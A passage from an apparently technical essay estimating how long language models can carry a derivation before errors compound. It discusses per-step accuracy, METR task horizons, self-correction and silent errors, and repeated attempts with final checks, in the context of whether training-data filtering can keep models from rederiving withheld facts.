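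There is some evidence of self-conditioning outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs on three tests of AI agents and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgements are subjective.

They then asked for the whole sum in a single response and searched for the largest number of additions that each model got right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, no model managed more than six. The table shows four of the results with reasoning. The last column gives the error rate that would produce 80% success at that length if p were constant.

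| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Newer models have replaced these 2025 ones and can probably do longer sums. The error rates are a poor guide to scientific derivations, because each step here only adds a number of at most two digits, while a step in a physics derivation usually involves much more. The rates also leave out any mistake that the model corrected before answering. In addition, a network can in principle add many numbers in parallel, so the task is less sequential than it looks. Sinha and colleagues therefore also tested models on multiplying a sequence of 2 × 2 matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. Without reasoning, models could not multiply even two matrices, and reasoning again helped substantially.

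They also found that models were much more accurate at looking up numbers alone, or at adding alone, than at doing both together. With the total number of additions fixed, accuracy depended on how the additions were divided into turns, and this effect differed between models. A tester who measures each skill separately, or uses only one format, may therefore get a misleading p.

### Measuring p on real derivations

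There are two practical ways to measure p on scientific derivations. Both need examples whose intermediate results the tester already knows.

One way to measure p is to give the model a correct derivation up to some line and ask for the next result. As with the corrected histories in the running-sum experiment, every earlier step is right, so the measurement fits the definition of p. Stopping at different lines shows whether p changes along the derivation. However, the correct lines give away part of the plan. The first two steps of the radiation law, for example, show where the argument is heading, so the measured p will be somewhat too high.

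The alternative is to let the model write the whole derivation, then to mark the first mistake in each run. Suppose a model attempts 50 derivations of 30 steps. It completes 30 without a mistake, and in the other 20 it makes its first mistake on step 15, on average. Counting each run only up to its first mistake, the model has taken 30 × 30 + 20 × 15 = 1,200 steps and made 20 mistakes. The error rate is 1.7% per step, so p is about 98.3%. p³⁰ is then about 60%, which agrees with 30 successes in 50 attempts.

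If the per-step accuracy p is constant, doubling the length of a derivation should square the success rate, so success rates at two lengths are enough for a quick check. A model that completes 80% of 20-step derivations should complete 64% of 40-step ones. If it completes far fewer, p is probably falling. If it completes more, it may be repairing mistakes, or the test may mix easy and hard problems.

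Even with 1,000 graded steps, the estimate of the horizon has a wide margin of error. If ten steps are wrong, the horizon could easily be from about 40 to 140 steps.

### Easy and hard problems in one average

Suppose that half of the problems in a test are easy for the model, with p = 0.99, and half are hard, with p = 0.90. The average per-step success rate is 0.945, and 0.945⁵⁰ is 6%. A developer might conclude that the model completes 6% of 50-step derivations. In fact it completes

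(0.99⁵⁰ + 0.90⁵⁰) / 2 = (60.5% + 0.5%) / 2 ≈ 30%.

Averaging the rates first gives an answer that is one-fifth of the correct value, because nearly all the successes come from the easy problems, and the average overstates how hard those problems are.

The mixture can also make p appear to rise during a derivation, even though no problem gets easier, because runs on hard problems tend to fail early and drop out. The model gets the first step right 94.5% of the time. Among the runs that are still correct after 50 steps, more than 99% are on easy problems, and the model gets their next step right about 98.9% of the time.

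This affects the two ways of measuring p differently. If the tester supplies the correct earlier lines, every problem stays in the test at every step, and the measured rate remains 94.5% throughout. If the tester marks first mistakes in complete runs, the rate rises. A large difference between the two rates therefore suggests that the problems vary in difficulty. Running each problem several times can also show this, since the model will repeatedly succeed on easy problems and fail on hard ones.

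A 50-step derivation in the easy group succeeds about 60% of the time, while one in the hard group succeeds about once in 200 attempts. The overall figure of 30% is far from both rates, so a developer worried about one particular fact also has to find out which group it belongs to.

### Formulas based on accumulating noise

Raju and Netrapalli replace the constant error rate with a model of how errors arise inside the network. When a language model produces a token, a mechanism called attention determines how much weight each earlier token gets. They suppose that these weights are slightly off, that the small errors add up as the task gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. For a task of length c, the accuracy a is

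a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where γ is the incomplete gamma function and Γ the ordinary gamma function. The parameter r measures the noise, and q is roughly the number of different ways in which the model can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2, the formula reduces to

a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

Accuracy stays close to 100% on short tasks, drops steeply as tasks get longer, and then declines more slowly. For very long tasks with q = 2, doubling the length cuts accuracy to about a quarter of its previous value.

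Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, including reversing lists, adding long numbers and the Tower of Hanoi, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. The formula fitted well in nearly every case, and they report that assuming a constant error rate per token did not fit well. The clear exception was ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. They suspected that the model was switching between methods, and when they made it follow one fixed procedure, the formula fitted.

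The good fit supports the shape of the curve more strongly than it supports the explanation. A version in which the noise grows more slowly with length fitted about as well, and the researchers preferred their own because its values of q were easier to interpret. Every task was also repetitive and used only a few symbols, unlike most scientific reasoning.

They also found that accuracy depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. When they told Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat numbers as polynomials, which labels each digit with its place, it multiplied more accurately than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a plain prompt. A tester who tries only one prompt may therefore underestimate what the same model can do with a better one.

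Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, make a more pessimistic proposal. In their model, each step adds some noise and also magnifies the noise already there. The reasoning breaks down when the total exceeds a tolerance Ψ, which happens after about

N* = (1/2λ) × ln(1 + Ψ(e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²)

steps. Here σ² is the noise that each step adds, and λ measures how fast old noise grows. Because of the logarithm, reducing the noise achieves very little. With λ = 0.1 and Ψ 1,000 times as large as σ², the limit is 27 steps, and halving the noise raises it only to about 30. Under the formula pⁿ, halving the error rate would double the horizon.

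The evidence for this claim is weak, though if it were right, filtering would be much more secure against better models. Li and colleagues report that success on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, falls below 10% once the reasoning exceeds about 20 steps. However, harder problems tend to need longer reasoning, so length may not be the cause. Their results for ordinary step-by-step reasoning are also hard to reconcile. Llama-3-70B scores 12.5% on this benchmark in one table, and Llama-3.1-70B scores 76.8% in another.

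A theoretical objection also comes from Raju and Netrapalli, who argue that having to choose a definite token at each step corrects small errors. If the model writes "7" when its internal state was only roughly at "7", the next step starts from an exact 7. Noise too small to change a token would then not grow from step to step.

### From steps to hours

Most evidence about realistic tasks measures length in time, not steps. METR fits a curve to its results,

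S = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where S is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The number h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls. Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simpler assumption that a model has a constant chance of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task, and showed that this fits METR's results reasonably well. The success rate S on a task that takes a person time t is then S = 2^(−t/h), where h is the model's half-life, the increase in task length that halves its success rate. This is the formula pⁿ with minutes in place of steps.

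Ord withdrew his proposal of a constant failure rate in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve, S = 2^(−(t/h)^k), which allows the failure rate to change during a task. The rate is constant when k = 1, falls when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on.

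That would be important for filtering, because a model that got through the early steps of a derivation would then be fairly likely to finish it. But a mix of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if β is at most 1, a collection of tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce METR's curve exactly. Fitting a Weibull curve to simulated tasks of this kind gave k = 0.53, although the failure rate never changed within any task. METR's tasks clearly differ in difficulty. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs on the same task were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

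Zhao uses the repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant within a task, succeeding at a one-hour task twice should be as hard as succeeding at a two-hour task once. If the rate falls during a task, doing the one-hour task twice should be harder, because the model has to get through the risky early part twice. If the rate rises, the two-hour task should be harder.

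No model in METR's data gave clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, all five of the most capable models gave evidence of a rising one. In the newer release, three of five models did so when Zhao compared runs from different batches, but none of ten did when the analysis used only tasks that METR had timed with real people. A rising rate could also mean that difficulty for a model grows faster than the time a person needs. The paper is a single-author preprint, AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, and the data cannot confirm its assumptions. Still, it gives good reason not to assume that a model becomes less likely to err as it goes along.

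### Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons

METR also publishes 80% horizons, which give another check on the constant-rate model. If S = 2^(−t/h), where h is the 50% horizon, success is 80% when t/h = log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32. The 80% horizon should therefore be about 32% of the 50% horizon.

METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take people 4 hours 49 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take them 27 minutes. The 80% horizon is therefore only 9% as long as the 50% horizon. If the model's failure rate were constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes.

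Part of the gap comes from METR's method. METR takes both horizons from one fitted log-logistic curve, so the 80% horizon is always 4^(−1/β) times the 50% horizon, where β sets the curve's steepness. That ratio is 25% if β = 1 and 9% if β is about 0.58. The 27-minute figure is an estimate from this curve, not an observed 80% success rate on 27-minute tasks. Results on tasks of every length determine β, so a few failures on very short tasks, or a few successes on very long ones, can flatten the curve and move the 80% horizon a long way.

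METR's fitting procedure also included a penalty on β², which favoured flatter curves. METR (2026) reported in a March note on its modelling assumptions that the penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong models and generally lowered 80% horizons. Both effects reduce the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. METR has since corrected this. It describes the curves as only slightly flatter than they should have been, so the penalty probably explains only a small part of the gap.

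Mixed difficulty probably accounts for more. In the mixture of p = 0.99 and p = 0.90 described above, overall success falls to 80% at about 4 steps and to 50% at about 17, a ratio of 24%, even though p is constant within each problem. METR's tasks are far more varied. According to *Against the METR graph*, a critical article in Transformer, the original suite of 170 contained 66 single-step tasks that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks of about a minute to 30 hours, and 7 AI research tasks of at least eight hours, so the short and long tasks are different kinds of work. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) reanalysed the results with a model that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and the 80% horizons changed by about a factor of ten.

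The estimates are also imprecise. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) put the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction. The error was larger for Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50% horizon could have been as low as 1 hour 49 minutes. Ord found the gap between this model's two horizons puzzling, because its value of Hamilton's k was similar to that of other models, and he suspected noise. The 9% ratio is thus good evidence against a single constant rate for all tasks, but it is little evidence of whether p changes within one derivation.

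The same note reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, while those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. A horizon from one field may therefore be badly wrong for another.

### How much the choice of curve matters

The curves agree fairly well near the 50% horizon, where most of the data are, but differ much more at the lengths that matter for filtering. The table sets every curve to 50% at the same length and compares them at other lengths, with q = 2 for the noise formula, k = 0.6 for the Weibull curve and β = 0.8 for the log-logistic curve.

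| Curve | Half the horizon | Twice the horizon | Ten times the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate (pⁿ) | 71% | 25% | 0.1% |
| Noise formula (Raju and Netrapalli) | 94% | 16% | 0.7% |
| Weibull | 63% | 35% | 6% |
| Log-logistic | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At ten times the horizon, a constant failure rate implies one success in a thousand attempts, while the log-logistic curve implies about one in seven. METR's data are not enough to determine which is right. Ord notes that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit about equally well, but their estimates of the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

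The two slowest-falling curves describe collections of tasks, and their long tails may come mostly from tasks that were easy for their length. These curves are probably too pessimistic about the filter when a derivation is known to be hard at every step. But a developer rarely knows this in advance, and the model may find the steps of a long derivation easy. Unless tests on similar derivations show a steeper decline, it is safer to assume one of these two curves.

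## Accounting for mistakes the model notices and repairs

The formula pⁿ assumes that every mistake is final, but reasoning models often notice a wrong line later and go back to fix it. A model that gets 98% of steps right and repairs none of its mistakes completes a 200-step derivation less than 2% of the time. If it catches and repairs nine mistakes in ten, only the remaining mistakes can ruin the derivation, and it completes the same 200 steps about two times in three.

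### A model that can recover

Suppose that after each step the model is either on track, with no uncorrected mistake in its derivation, or off track. An on-track model makes a mistake on the next step with probability e, and an off-track model corrects its derivation on the next step with probability r. Miranda suggests this kind of two-state chain as an alternative to pⁿ for models that work with a proof checker, though he gives no data on which fits better.

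If sₙ is the chance of being on track after n steps, then

sₙ = (1 − e) sₙ₋₁ + r (1 − sₙ₋₁).

The upper limit that Dziri and colleagues proved has the same form, except that their recovery happened by luck and this one is deliberate. For a model that starts on track, the solution is

sₙ = s + (1 − s)(1 − e − r)ⁿ, where s = r/(e + r).

The second term shrinks towards zero, so the chance settles at s. With e = 0.02 and r = 0.10, s is 83%. The chance falls to 85% after 20 steps and hardly changes after that, however long the derivation is.

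This is too optimistic. Suppose the model spends another 20 steps checking at the end, makes no new mistakes and keeps the same repair rate. The chance that a mistake remains is then 17% × 0.9²⁰, or about 2%, so the model would get derivations of any length right about 98% of the time. In tests, however, even reasoning models become less accurate at counting words or adding numbers as the task gets longer.

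A language model can read the same wrong line ten times and accept it every time. The chain doesn't capture this because it gives every mistake the same chance of repair at every step, which implies that the model would eventually find them all.

### Silent errors

A silent error is a mistake that neither the model nor any check in use detects. Let d be the share of mistakes that the model catches and repairs before it answers. The rest are silent errors, and they compound as before, so the chance of a correct result is

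(1 − e(1 − d))ⁿ.

The table uses e = 0.02 throughout.

| Share of mistakes caught (d) | Silent errors | Success at 200 steps | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 step in 50 | 2% | 34 |
| 50% | 1 step in 100 | 13% | 69 |
| 90% | 1 step in 500 | 67% | 346 |
| 99% | 1 step in 5,000 | 96% | 3,465 |

A model that catches 90% of its mistakes has a horizon ten times as long as one that catches none, and raising the rate from 90% to 99% makes the horizon ten times longer again. A small gain in self-checking can therefore undermine a filter, just as a small gain in per-step accuracy can.

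Short tests cannot distinguish between the two formulas. At 100 steps, the two-state chain gives 83% and the silent-error formula with d = 0.9 gives 82%, but at 1,000 steps they give 83% and 14%.

Checking can also introduce errors, because a model may "correct" a line that was right. If it makes a share f of its correct steps wrong, the error rate per step becomes e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f. With e = 0.02 and d = 0.9, wrongly changing one correct step in 500 lowers the success rate at 200 steps from 67% to 45%. If the model wrongly changes more than about one in 55, it would do better not to check.

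### Noticing, locating and repairing a mistake

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides self-correction into detection (noticing that something is wrong), localisation (finding the faulty step) and correction. If a repair needs all three, d is the product of their success rates. A model that detects 80% of its mistakes, locates 70% of those it detects and corrects 90% of those it locates has a d of about 50%.

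*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a 97-step piece of reasoning that failed because the model did not locate its original mistake. The model had mishandled a borrow in a digit-by-digit calculation, which later led to impossible values. It noticed that something was wrong, but kept recomputing the digits where those values appeared instead of the earlier step that caused them.

Early results on self-correction were discouraging. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models asked to review their own reasoning, without being told whether it was right, often changed correct answers to wrong ones. Tyen and colleagues found that models could fix a mistake when told where it was, but were poor at finding the first mistake themselves. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), concluded that self-correction works when models have reliable outside feedback or have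 been fine-tuned (trained further) on a large amount of suitable data.

Li measured noticing and repairing mistakes separately, using three models that were already old and 500 of the harder problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. For each wrong solution, Li asked the model whether it was correct, asked the model in a separate prompt to check and fix it, and then allowed up to three rounds of checking and solving again.

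| Model | Wrong solutions | Noticed | Fixed in one review | Fixed within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 82% | 27% | 68% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10% | 29% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 57% | 17% | 20% |

Claude 3 Haiku fixed almost three times as many solutions as it recognised as wrong. A model can apparently repair a mistake without identifying it, by doing the problem again, so the detection rate is not an upper limit on d. The detection rates are also hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong solutions, and a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100%. Without correct solutions in the test, the experiment also does not show how many of them a review would have made wrong.

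Li notes the paradox that the most accurate model, DeepSeek-Chat, fixed the smallest share of its mistakes. Li proposes that strong models seldom make shallow mistakes in arithmetic, so their remaining mistakes are deeper ones in setting up the problem. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 mistakes, the margins of error overlap, and the models themselves sorted their mistakes into types. Li also states that all three models did worse when told where they thought the mistake was, but DeepSeek-Chat fixed 8 of its 30 mistakes that way, up from 5.

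### Finding the first mistake

Newer models are much better at locating mistakes in short problems. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the test by Tyen and colleagues in which a model must identify the first wrong step in a piece of reasoning. Across five kinds of task, GPT-4 was right 17% to 62% of the time, and the reasoning model o3 64% to 92%.

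Long reasoning is harder to check. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, collected 1,236 long solutions by reasoning models in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. They chose solutions likely to contain mistakes, divided each into sections (16 on average), and had people with postgraduate degrees mark the faulty ones. They then asked models to find the faulty sections. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, found 57% of them on average, and only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. Scores fell as the solutions got longer. The reasoning models they tested were also worse at finding mistakes in their own work than in other models' work, with DeepSeek-R1 scoring 36% lower on its own.

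These models date from early 2025 or before, and later ones do better. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 8,509 steps in 1,000 records of AI agents using tools such as search engines, and 20 models then labeled the same steps as correct, neutral or wrong. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning switched on, agreed with the human labels on 81.6% of steps, but it correctly identified the first mistake, or the absence of any, in only 65.8% of the records. Fan and colleagues suggest that one early mistake causes so many later ones that the original is hard to pick out. The strongest models also tended to label too many steps as correct, which in a derivation would mean more silent errors.

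The figures are not estimates of d, because the tasks averaged between 3 and 16 steps and the models were judging other models' actions rather than their own derivations. The figures do show that a checker can label most steps correctly and still miss the one a model has to find to repair a derivation.

### Training a model to repair itself

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it doesn't know better, or because it knows better but doesn't check. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. If the model corrects the user but not itself, it clearly has the necessary knowledge. Tsui's measure of the difference is

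blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own mistake) / (accuracy after the user's mistake).

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when a mistake is in its own answer instead of the user's message. A model that recovers from 60% of the user's mistakes and 21% of the same mistakes in its own answer has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% over 14 models without reasoning training and close to zero for reasoning models.

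Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Words such as "Wait" and "However", which often introduce a correction, hardly ever appear in the polished example answers that developers use to train ordinary chatbots. In two large collections of examples written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. When Tsui fine-tuned a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake, without any training, shrank the average blind spot by 89%.

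Reinforcement learning can also teach models to notice and repair mistakes, because an answer that contains a mistake and its correction still earns the reward. Von Recum and colleagues cite two methods, SCoRe and S²R, that directly reward models for checking and correcting their own work, and they report that both improved reasoning.

Over 98% of Tsui's training examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the fine-tuned model became better at correcting mathematical mistakes. Self-correction therefore seems to carry over between subjects. If a developer removes one subject from the training data, the model should still check its work on that subject about as thoroughly as on any other, although it will have less knowledge to check against.

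### Mistakes inserted into a model's own reasoning

The most direct way to measure repair is to insert a mistake into a reasoning model's work and let the model continue. Von Recum and colleagues did this with nine open models of up to 32 billion parameters, on problems in mathematics, science and logic. They cut off each model's correct reasoning at one of five points and had another model write a plausible but wrong next step. The original model then wrote eight separate continuations from that step.

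Nearly all the models recovered from nearly all the mistakes. In a harder version with logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, with a paragraph of the model's own reasoning between them. The accuracy of QwQ-32B fell from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five. A mid-sized model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fell from 95% to 88%, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 63% to 46%. After a single wrong step in mathematics, recovery lengthened the remaining reasoning by 9% to 32% for eight of the nine models.

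Models usually recovered after expressing doubt with a phrase such as "Wait, that's not quite right". The researchers also paraphrased the earlier reasoning, which made it sound more confident. When the models continued from the paraphrase, they expressed doubt roughly half as often as usual, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, including the insertion of false statements. A model's d therefore depends partly on its writing style, and a tester who makes the model answer in terse, confident prose may underestimate d.

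In other respects these results overestimate d. The researchers used only problems that every model had already solved, so the models had the knowledge to see that the inserted step was wrong. The step was also written in another model's style, which may have revealed that it was inserted. The models expressed some extra doubt even when the inserted step was correct.

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared inserted mistakes with natural ones. They added an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, to the reasoning of four open models working on school and competition problems. Three of the models, based on DeepSeek-R1, often carried the mistake through to a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right final answer. They did this on 55% to 78% of the school problems. The fourth, Qwen3-4B, more often corrected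 the mistake explicitly.

Without inserted mistakes, the pattern almost disappeared. When the models reached a wrong conclusion through their own mistakes, they gave the right final answer in at most 11% of cases, and in some tests never. These cases exclude mistakes that a model had already repaired during its reasoning, since those would not have led to a wrong conclusion. Models may therefore repair more than 11% of their natural mistakes overall, but the ones that survive a model's checking are very hard for that model to correct.

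### Early mistakes

A mistake near the start affects more of the derivation, but it also leaves the model more steps in which to notice and repair it. In experiments by von Recum and colleagues, mistakes inserted early did more harm than those inserted late.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, found a stronger effect in a different kind of task. Llama 3.1 8B answered questions by moving from fact to fact through a network of linked facts. When it chose whichever next move looked best, it usually went wrong within the first few moves and rarely recovered. Keeping several candidate routes open only delayed the failure. When the model simulated where each move would lead before choosing, it went wrong later and recovered more often, wherever the first mistake occurred.

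Wang and colleagues tested a small model without reasoning training and concluded that step-by-step reasoning cannot replace planning. That conclusion is too broad, because their result is weak evidence about models that can write "this approach isn't working" and start again. But the result does concern a kind of mistake that the running-sum test leaves out. In a derivation, a model can choose an unhelpful approach and carry out every step correctly. Checking each step will not catch this mistake, because no step is wrong.

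### Slips and false beliefs

Inserted mistakes are easy to repair and surviving natural ones are not, which suggests that we should not use a single d for all mistakes. A slip is a mistake that a model makes on some attempts but not on others, such as a dropped minus sign. Re-reading can catch it because the model usually gets that step right. A false belief is a wrong statement that the model produces on nearly every attempt and accepts when it checks its work. (The term implies nothing about whether language models have beliefs in the way people do.)

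A model deriving the radiation law, u = aT⁴, can catch some mistakes by re-reading its work, but not others. The derivation assumes that radiation exerts a pressure of one-third of its energy density, u/3. If the model drops the factor of 1/3 halfway through, it can find the mistake by comparing the faulty line with the premise it wrote down earlier. But if a filter has removed that premise, the model might instead use 2u/3, the pressure of an ordinary monatomic gas. The derivation then gives 5u = 2T du/dT, so the energy density grows as T to the power 2.5. Re-reading would not reveal this mistake, because every line follows correctly from the one before.

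Gaps in a model's knowledge are likely to produce false beliefs for two reasons. First, a model that lacks a fact still has to write something, and the rest of its training data tends to suggest the same substitute each time. Second, the model has to check its work with the same incomplete knowledge it used to write.

But neither outcome is certain. The model may say that it doesn't know the pressure, or it may guess differently on each attempt. A model that knows how much momentum light carries can also derive the pressure, get u/3, and see that 2u/3 was wrong. A false belief goes unnoticed only if nothing else the model knows contradicts it, or if the model never makes the comparison.

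### Evidence that gaps cause false beliefs

Tsui's data come closest to testing whether uncorrected mistakes are false beliefs or slips. Besides inserting mistakes, Tsui took mistakes that models had made on their own and failed to correct, and showed them to the same models as if a user had made them. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these, so they evidently had the knowledge to catch those mistakes earlier but had failed to check. The other 90% or so could be false beliefs or slips that the models overlooked twice.

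He and colleagues found that models recognise calculation mistakes most easily and strategy mistakes least easily. They also found that lack of knowledge is a common cause of mistakes in science. In physics, chemistry and biology, 17% of the mistakes were errors of knowledge and another 20% were errors of understanding. This fits the idea that scientific derivations contain more of the kind of mistakes that models overlook, although the study did not check whether those mistakes recur from one attempt to the next. METR's repeated runs show that failures recur, since in most sets of runs on the same task the model either always succeeded or always failed. But a model can find a task too hard for many reasons other than a false belief.

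However, some evidence suggests that models may have an internal signal of their mistakes even when they express high confidence. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its reasoning was correct. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a classifier given only the written text scored 0.59. Yet the models rated their confidence at 4.55 out of 5 when they were wrong, almost as high as the 4.87 they gave when they were right.

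However, the classifier already scored 0.79 after the first step, when many of the mistakes had probably not happened yet, so the trace may partly reflect how difficult a problem is for the model. Yuan and colleagues also could not use the signal to correct the mistakes. Phan and colleagues strengthened a similar signal inside the model, which improved both its detection of mistakes and its final answers. They had extracted their signal from runs in which models recovered from inserted arithmetic mistakes, which are close to slips, and this may be why it was more useful.

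The claim that gaps tend to cause false beliefs is reasonable but unproven, because nobody in these studies removed a fact from a model's training data and examined the resulting mistakes.

### What this means for the estimate

Suppose that a model makes a mistake on 2% of steps. Slips account for 1.8%, and it catches 95% of them. False beliefs account for the other 0.2%, and it catches 10% of them. The rate of silent errors is

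1.8% × 0.05 + 0.2% × 0.9 = 0.27%,

which gives 58% success at 200 steps. False beliefs are only a tenth of the mistakes but two-thirds of the silent errors. If the model learned to catch every slip, success would rise only to 70%. If a filter raised the rate of false beliefs to 1%, success would fall to 14%.

These rates are invented, but they show why we could underestimate a filter's effect if we use a d measured on ordinary problems. Most of that effect may come from turning steps that the model would have got right, or could have repaired, into false beliefs. The 14% is also an average over many derivations. A derivation affected by a false belief will fail on nearly every attempt, while one that avoids them all may succeed most of the time.

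Researchers should measure d, the fraction of mistakes the model repairs, on mistakes the model makes itself rather than on inserted ones. Suppose a model attempts 50 derivations of 30 steps each, and graders find 60 mistakes, 45 of which the model repairs before it answers. Then the error rate per step, e, is 4%, d is 75%, and the rate of silent errors is 1% per step. The model should complete about 74% of such derivations correctly, compared with 29% if it repaired nothing.

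The graders can then have the model repeat each step where it made a mistake and didn't repair it, perhaps 20 times, starting from the correct earlier lines. If it is wrong once or twice, the mistake was probably a slip. If it gives the same wrong result nearly every time, they should show that result to the model in a new conversation, where it no longer appears as the model's own work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing in a separate conversation for much the same reason. If the model still accepts the result in the new conversation, the mistake is for practical purposes a false belief, and giving the model more time to check the same derivation is unlikely to remove it.

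## Accounting for repeated attempts and outside checks

The formulas so far give the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Even if a model doesn't notice its mistakes, someone who wants a missing fact can run it from the beginning thousands of times. How much this helps depends on whether they can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Many attempts and one final check

A final check is a test that works only on the finished result, such as comparing a calculated boiling point with a thermometer reading. One attempt at a derivation of n steps fails with probability 1 − pⁿ. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

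1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ.

Setting this to 50% and solving for the length gives

n = ln(1 − 2^(−1/k)) / ln(p).

When k is large, 1 − 2^(−1/k) is close to 0.69/k, so the length grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

| Attempts (k) | Steps at 50% success, p = 0.95 | Steps at 50% success, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.5 | 69 |
| 10 | 53 | 269 |
| 100 | 97 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 142 | 724 |
| 1,000,000 | 276 | 1,411 |

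Once there are more than a few attempts, doubling their number extends the reachable derivation by about one horizon length, whatever p is, because the extra length halves each attempt's chance of success and doubling the attempts makes up for that. A thousand attempts therefore reach about ten times as far as one, and a million about twenty times.

Repeated attempts are not independent, because a model tends to fail in the same places. Take the earlier mixture of 50-step derivations, half with p = 0.99 and half with p = 0.90, where the model succeeds on 30% of attempts overall. At least one of ten attempts almost always succeeds on a derivation from the easy half, but only 5% of the time on one from the hard half, which gives about 52% overall. Treating 30% as the chance of success for every derivation would give 97% instead. If a derivation depends on a false belief that the model repeats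 on every attempt, more attempts will not help.

The final check also has to be very reliable when correct answers are rare. If one attempt in 1,000 is correct and the check wrongly accepts 1% of wrong answers, 1,000 attempts produce about one correct answer and ten wrong ones that pass. Someone who trusts the first answer that passes will be wrong about ten times in eleven.

A slow check limits the number of useful attempts. A model can produce 1,000 candidates in a day, but at one experiment a week, testing them all would take 19 years.

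A good final check can make the derivation unnecessary. Someone who can measure heat radiation can find the exponent in u = aT⁴ without deriving it, by testing T, T², T³ and T⁴ in turn. A long derivation makes a fact hard to find only if there are too many plausible answers to test.

### Choosing without a check

Without a final check, k attempts produce a list of k candidates. The list is more likely to contain the right answer as k grows, but picking from it at random gives the same chance of success as a single attempt, pⁿ. Gan, Liao and Liu (2025), in *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking*, express this as a product:

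chance of success = chance of generating a correct answer × chance of selecting it.

Extra attempts raise the chance of generating a correct answer, but they also give the selector more wrong answers to choose from. Gan and colleagues also analyse methods that select among k candidates at every step. Their upper limit on success is higher than for a single attempt only if the selector picks a correct candidate with probability above 1/k, the success rate of a random pick when exactly one candidate is correct. Selection errors also compound, so a selector that chooses correctly at 95% of steps gets through 50 steps without a wrong choice only 8% of the time.

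The most common way to select an answer without an outside check is majority voting, which picks the most frequent answer. The right answer needs more votes than any single wrong answer, but not a majority. If 20% of attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer appears in more than 5%, voting over enough attempts will almost certainly select the right one.

Voting can work even when success is rare, if no two wrong answers are the same. If 1% of attempts are correct, about 168 attempts give a 50% chance that the right answer appears at least twice. With a perfect final check, 69 attempts would give a 50% chance of finding it. Under these ideal conditions, voting takes less than three times as many attempts as checking.

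Those conditions depend on the kind of answer. Two faulty calculations are unlikely to produce the same ten-digit number by chance, but an exponent has only a few plausible values, so wrong derivations will often arrive at the same one.

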